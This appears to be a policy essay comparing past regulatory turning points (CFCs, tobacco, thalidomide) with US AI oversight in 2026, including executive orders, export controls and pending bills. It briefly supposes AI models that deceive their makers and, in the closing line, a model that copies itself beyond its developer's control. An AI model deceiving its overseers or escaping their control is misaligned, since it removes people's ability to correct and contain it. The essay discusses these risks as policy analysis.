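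Governments agreed to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer after the largest producer dropped its opposition. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, opposed most limits for a decade. It had researched some substitutes, but they cost more, so nobody would buy them while CFCs remained legal. In 1986 DuPont began to support international limits. American producers faced a lawsuit that could have forced the United States to regulate alone, while a treaty would also bind their foreign rivals. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve production of the main CFCs.

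Profit only partly explains why DuPont stopped making CFCs. British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, but DuPont was still refusing to stop in early March 1988. It changed its mind within weeks, after a scientific panel found that ozone was thinning over populated countries. Giving up CFCs was potentially profitable, and DuPont could also afford it because they provided only about 2% of its revenue.

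Tobacco companies held out longest. Between 1954 and 1994 smokers brought more than 800 claims but never collected damages, because the companies could outspend them and juries thought they had chosen the risk. In 1994 Mississippi sued to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers, arguing that taxpayers had not chosen to smoke. Other states followed, a paralegal leaked thousands of pages of one company's documents, and Minnesota's lawsuit forced the industry to hand over about 35 million pages, which showed how much it had long known about the dangers of smoking. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years and accept limits on advertising. A broader bill still failed in Congress that year, and the FDA did not gain authority over tobacco until 2009.

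| What weakened resistance | Older case | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims | Thalidomide | Hacked companies, but no reported deaths or injuries |
| A bill already in Congress | Thalidomide | Yes, including the FRONTIER Act |
| A substitute the industry can sell | Ozone | For encryption, but not for frontier models |
| Producers that want a rule to bind their rivals | Ozone | Some. Anthropic and OpenAI backed vetting that Musk and Zuckerberg opposed |
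| Power to force open company files | Tobacco | Limited, mainly through regulators' inquiries |

The biggest difference between AI and CFCs is that DuPont could sell another refrigerant that did the same job, while a company that gives up its most capable model has nothing equivalent to offer. Encryption is more like CFCs, because the US standards agency approved replacement methods in 2024 and the companies that found the danger can support an upgrade without giving up their products. AI companies have been more open than tobacco companies were, since they disclosed the agent incidents themselves, but outsiders still know little beyond what the companies chose to reveal.

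### What shocks produce

The American responses of 2026 were fast. The June order came about two months after the announcement of Mythos, and the export letter took effect within hours. Congress has spent far longer on its bills without passing one. These responses show that a government can take a model off the market in an evening, which matters to anyone who fears a dangerous release.

The policy moved quickly because it used the president's existing powers, but those powers limit what it can cover. The June order's test for covered models concerns cyberattacks, so a model that deceived its makers or helped someone grow a pathogen might never be covered if it was mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift in federal policy from safety, such as making models follow human values, to security against attackers. Security agencies have authority, money and classified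 evidence, so their part of the problem gets attention first, while no department is responsible for preventing loss of control of AI.

These powers are also easy to reverse. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and Biden's order on AI lasted less than 15 months. The administration can reimpose the controls as quickly as it lifted them, possibly against a company it dislikes. Conner suggests that a president could delay one developer's model while approving a model from a competitor in which his family has invested.

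Some policies adopted after a scare last. The 1962 drug law still governs American medicine because Congress passed it and the FDA then built its staff and methods around it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* suggests that the June order could be the start of a similarly lasting policy. The order's cyber benchmark could serve a later, compulsory system, as Sacks feared.

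### Should a bill be ready before the next scare?

The events of 2026 support preparing in advance. The order used existing testing arrangements, and the Commission and the Federal Trade Commission could respond to the agent incidents because they already had the powers to do so. California needed a year to replace SB 1047 after its veto, so a legislature that began drafting after a disaster might well miss the chance to pass a law. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, wants compulsory incident reports and powers to investigate and respond "in place before the next major incident".

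A bill drafted before a crisis may not address the problem the crisis exposed. After the thalidomide scandal, Congress required drugmakers to prove that their drugs were effective. But the scandal was about safety. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, and Kelsey had kept it off the US market under the old law. The effectiveness rule has many defenders, but people can also use a crisis to pass worse ideas. Supporters of preemption have draft bills too, and could attach a ban on state AI laws to the first emergency bill after an accident. Technical details also become outdated quickly, and SB 53's computing threshold may already be too high to cover some leading models.

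A stronger objection applies to drafting emergency powers. Cato complains that officials can already remove a model without publishing their reasons or allowing an appeal, and a hasty statute could make that permanent. Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review. Anthropic, which has faced such action, also accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process. People who disagree about almost everything else could start drafting that statute now, leaving the technical threshold to an agency that must update it and having the power expire unless Congress renews it.

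Drafting a law is easy compared with passing one while the public is thinking about something else. Yet waiting for a disaster to win the votes is a poor plan for the worst AI risks. Congress had time to act after thalidomide because the harm stopped once the drug was off the market. Passing a law would not stop a model that had already copied itself beyond its developer's control.
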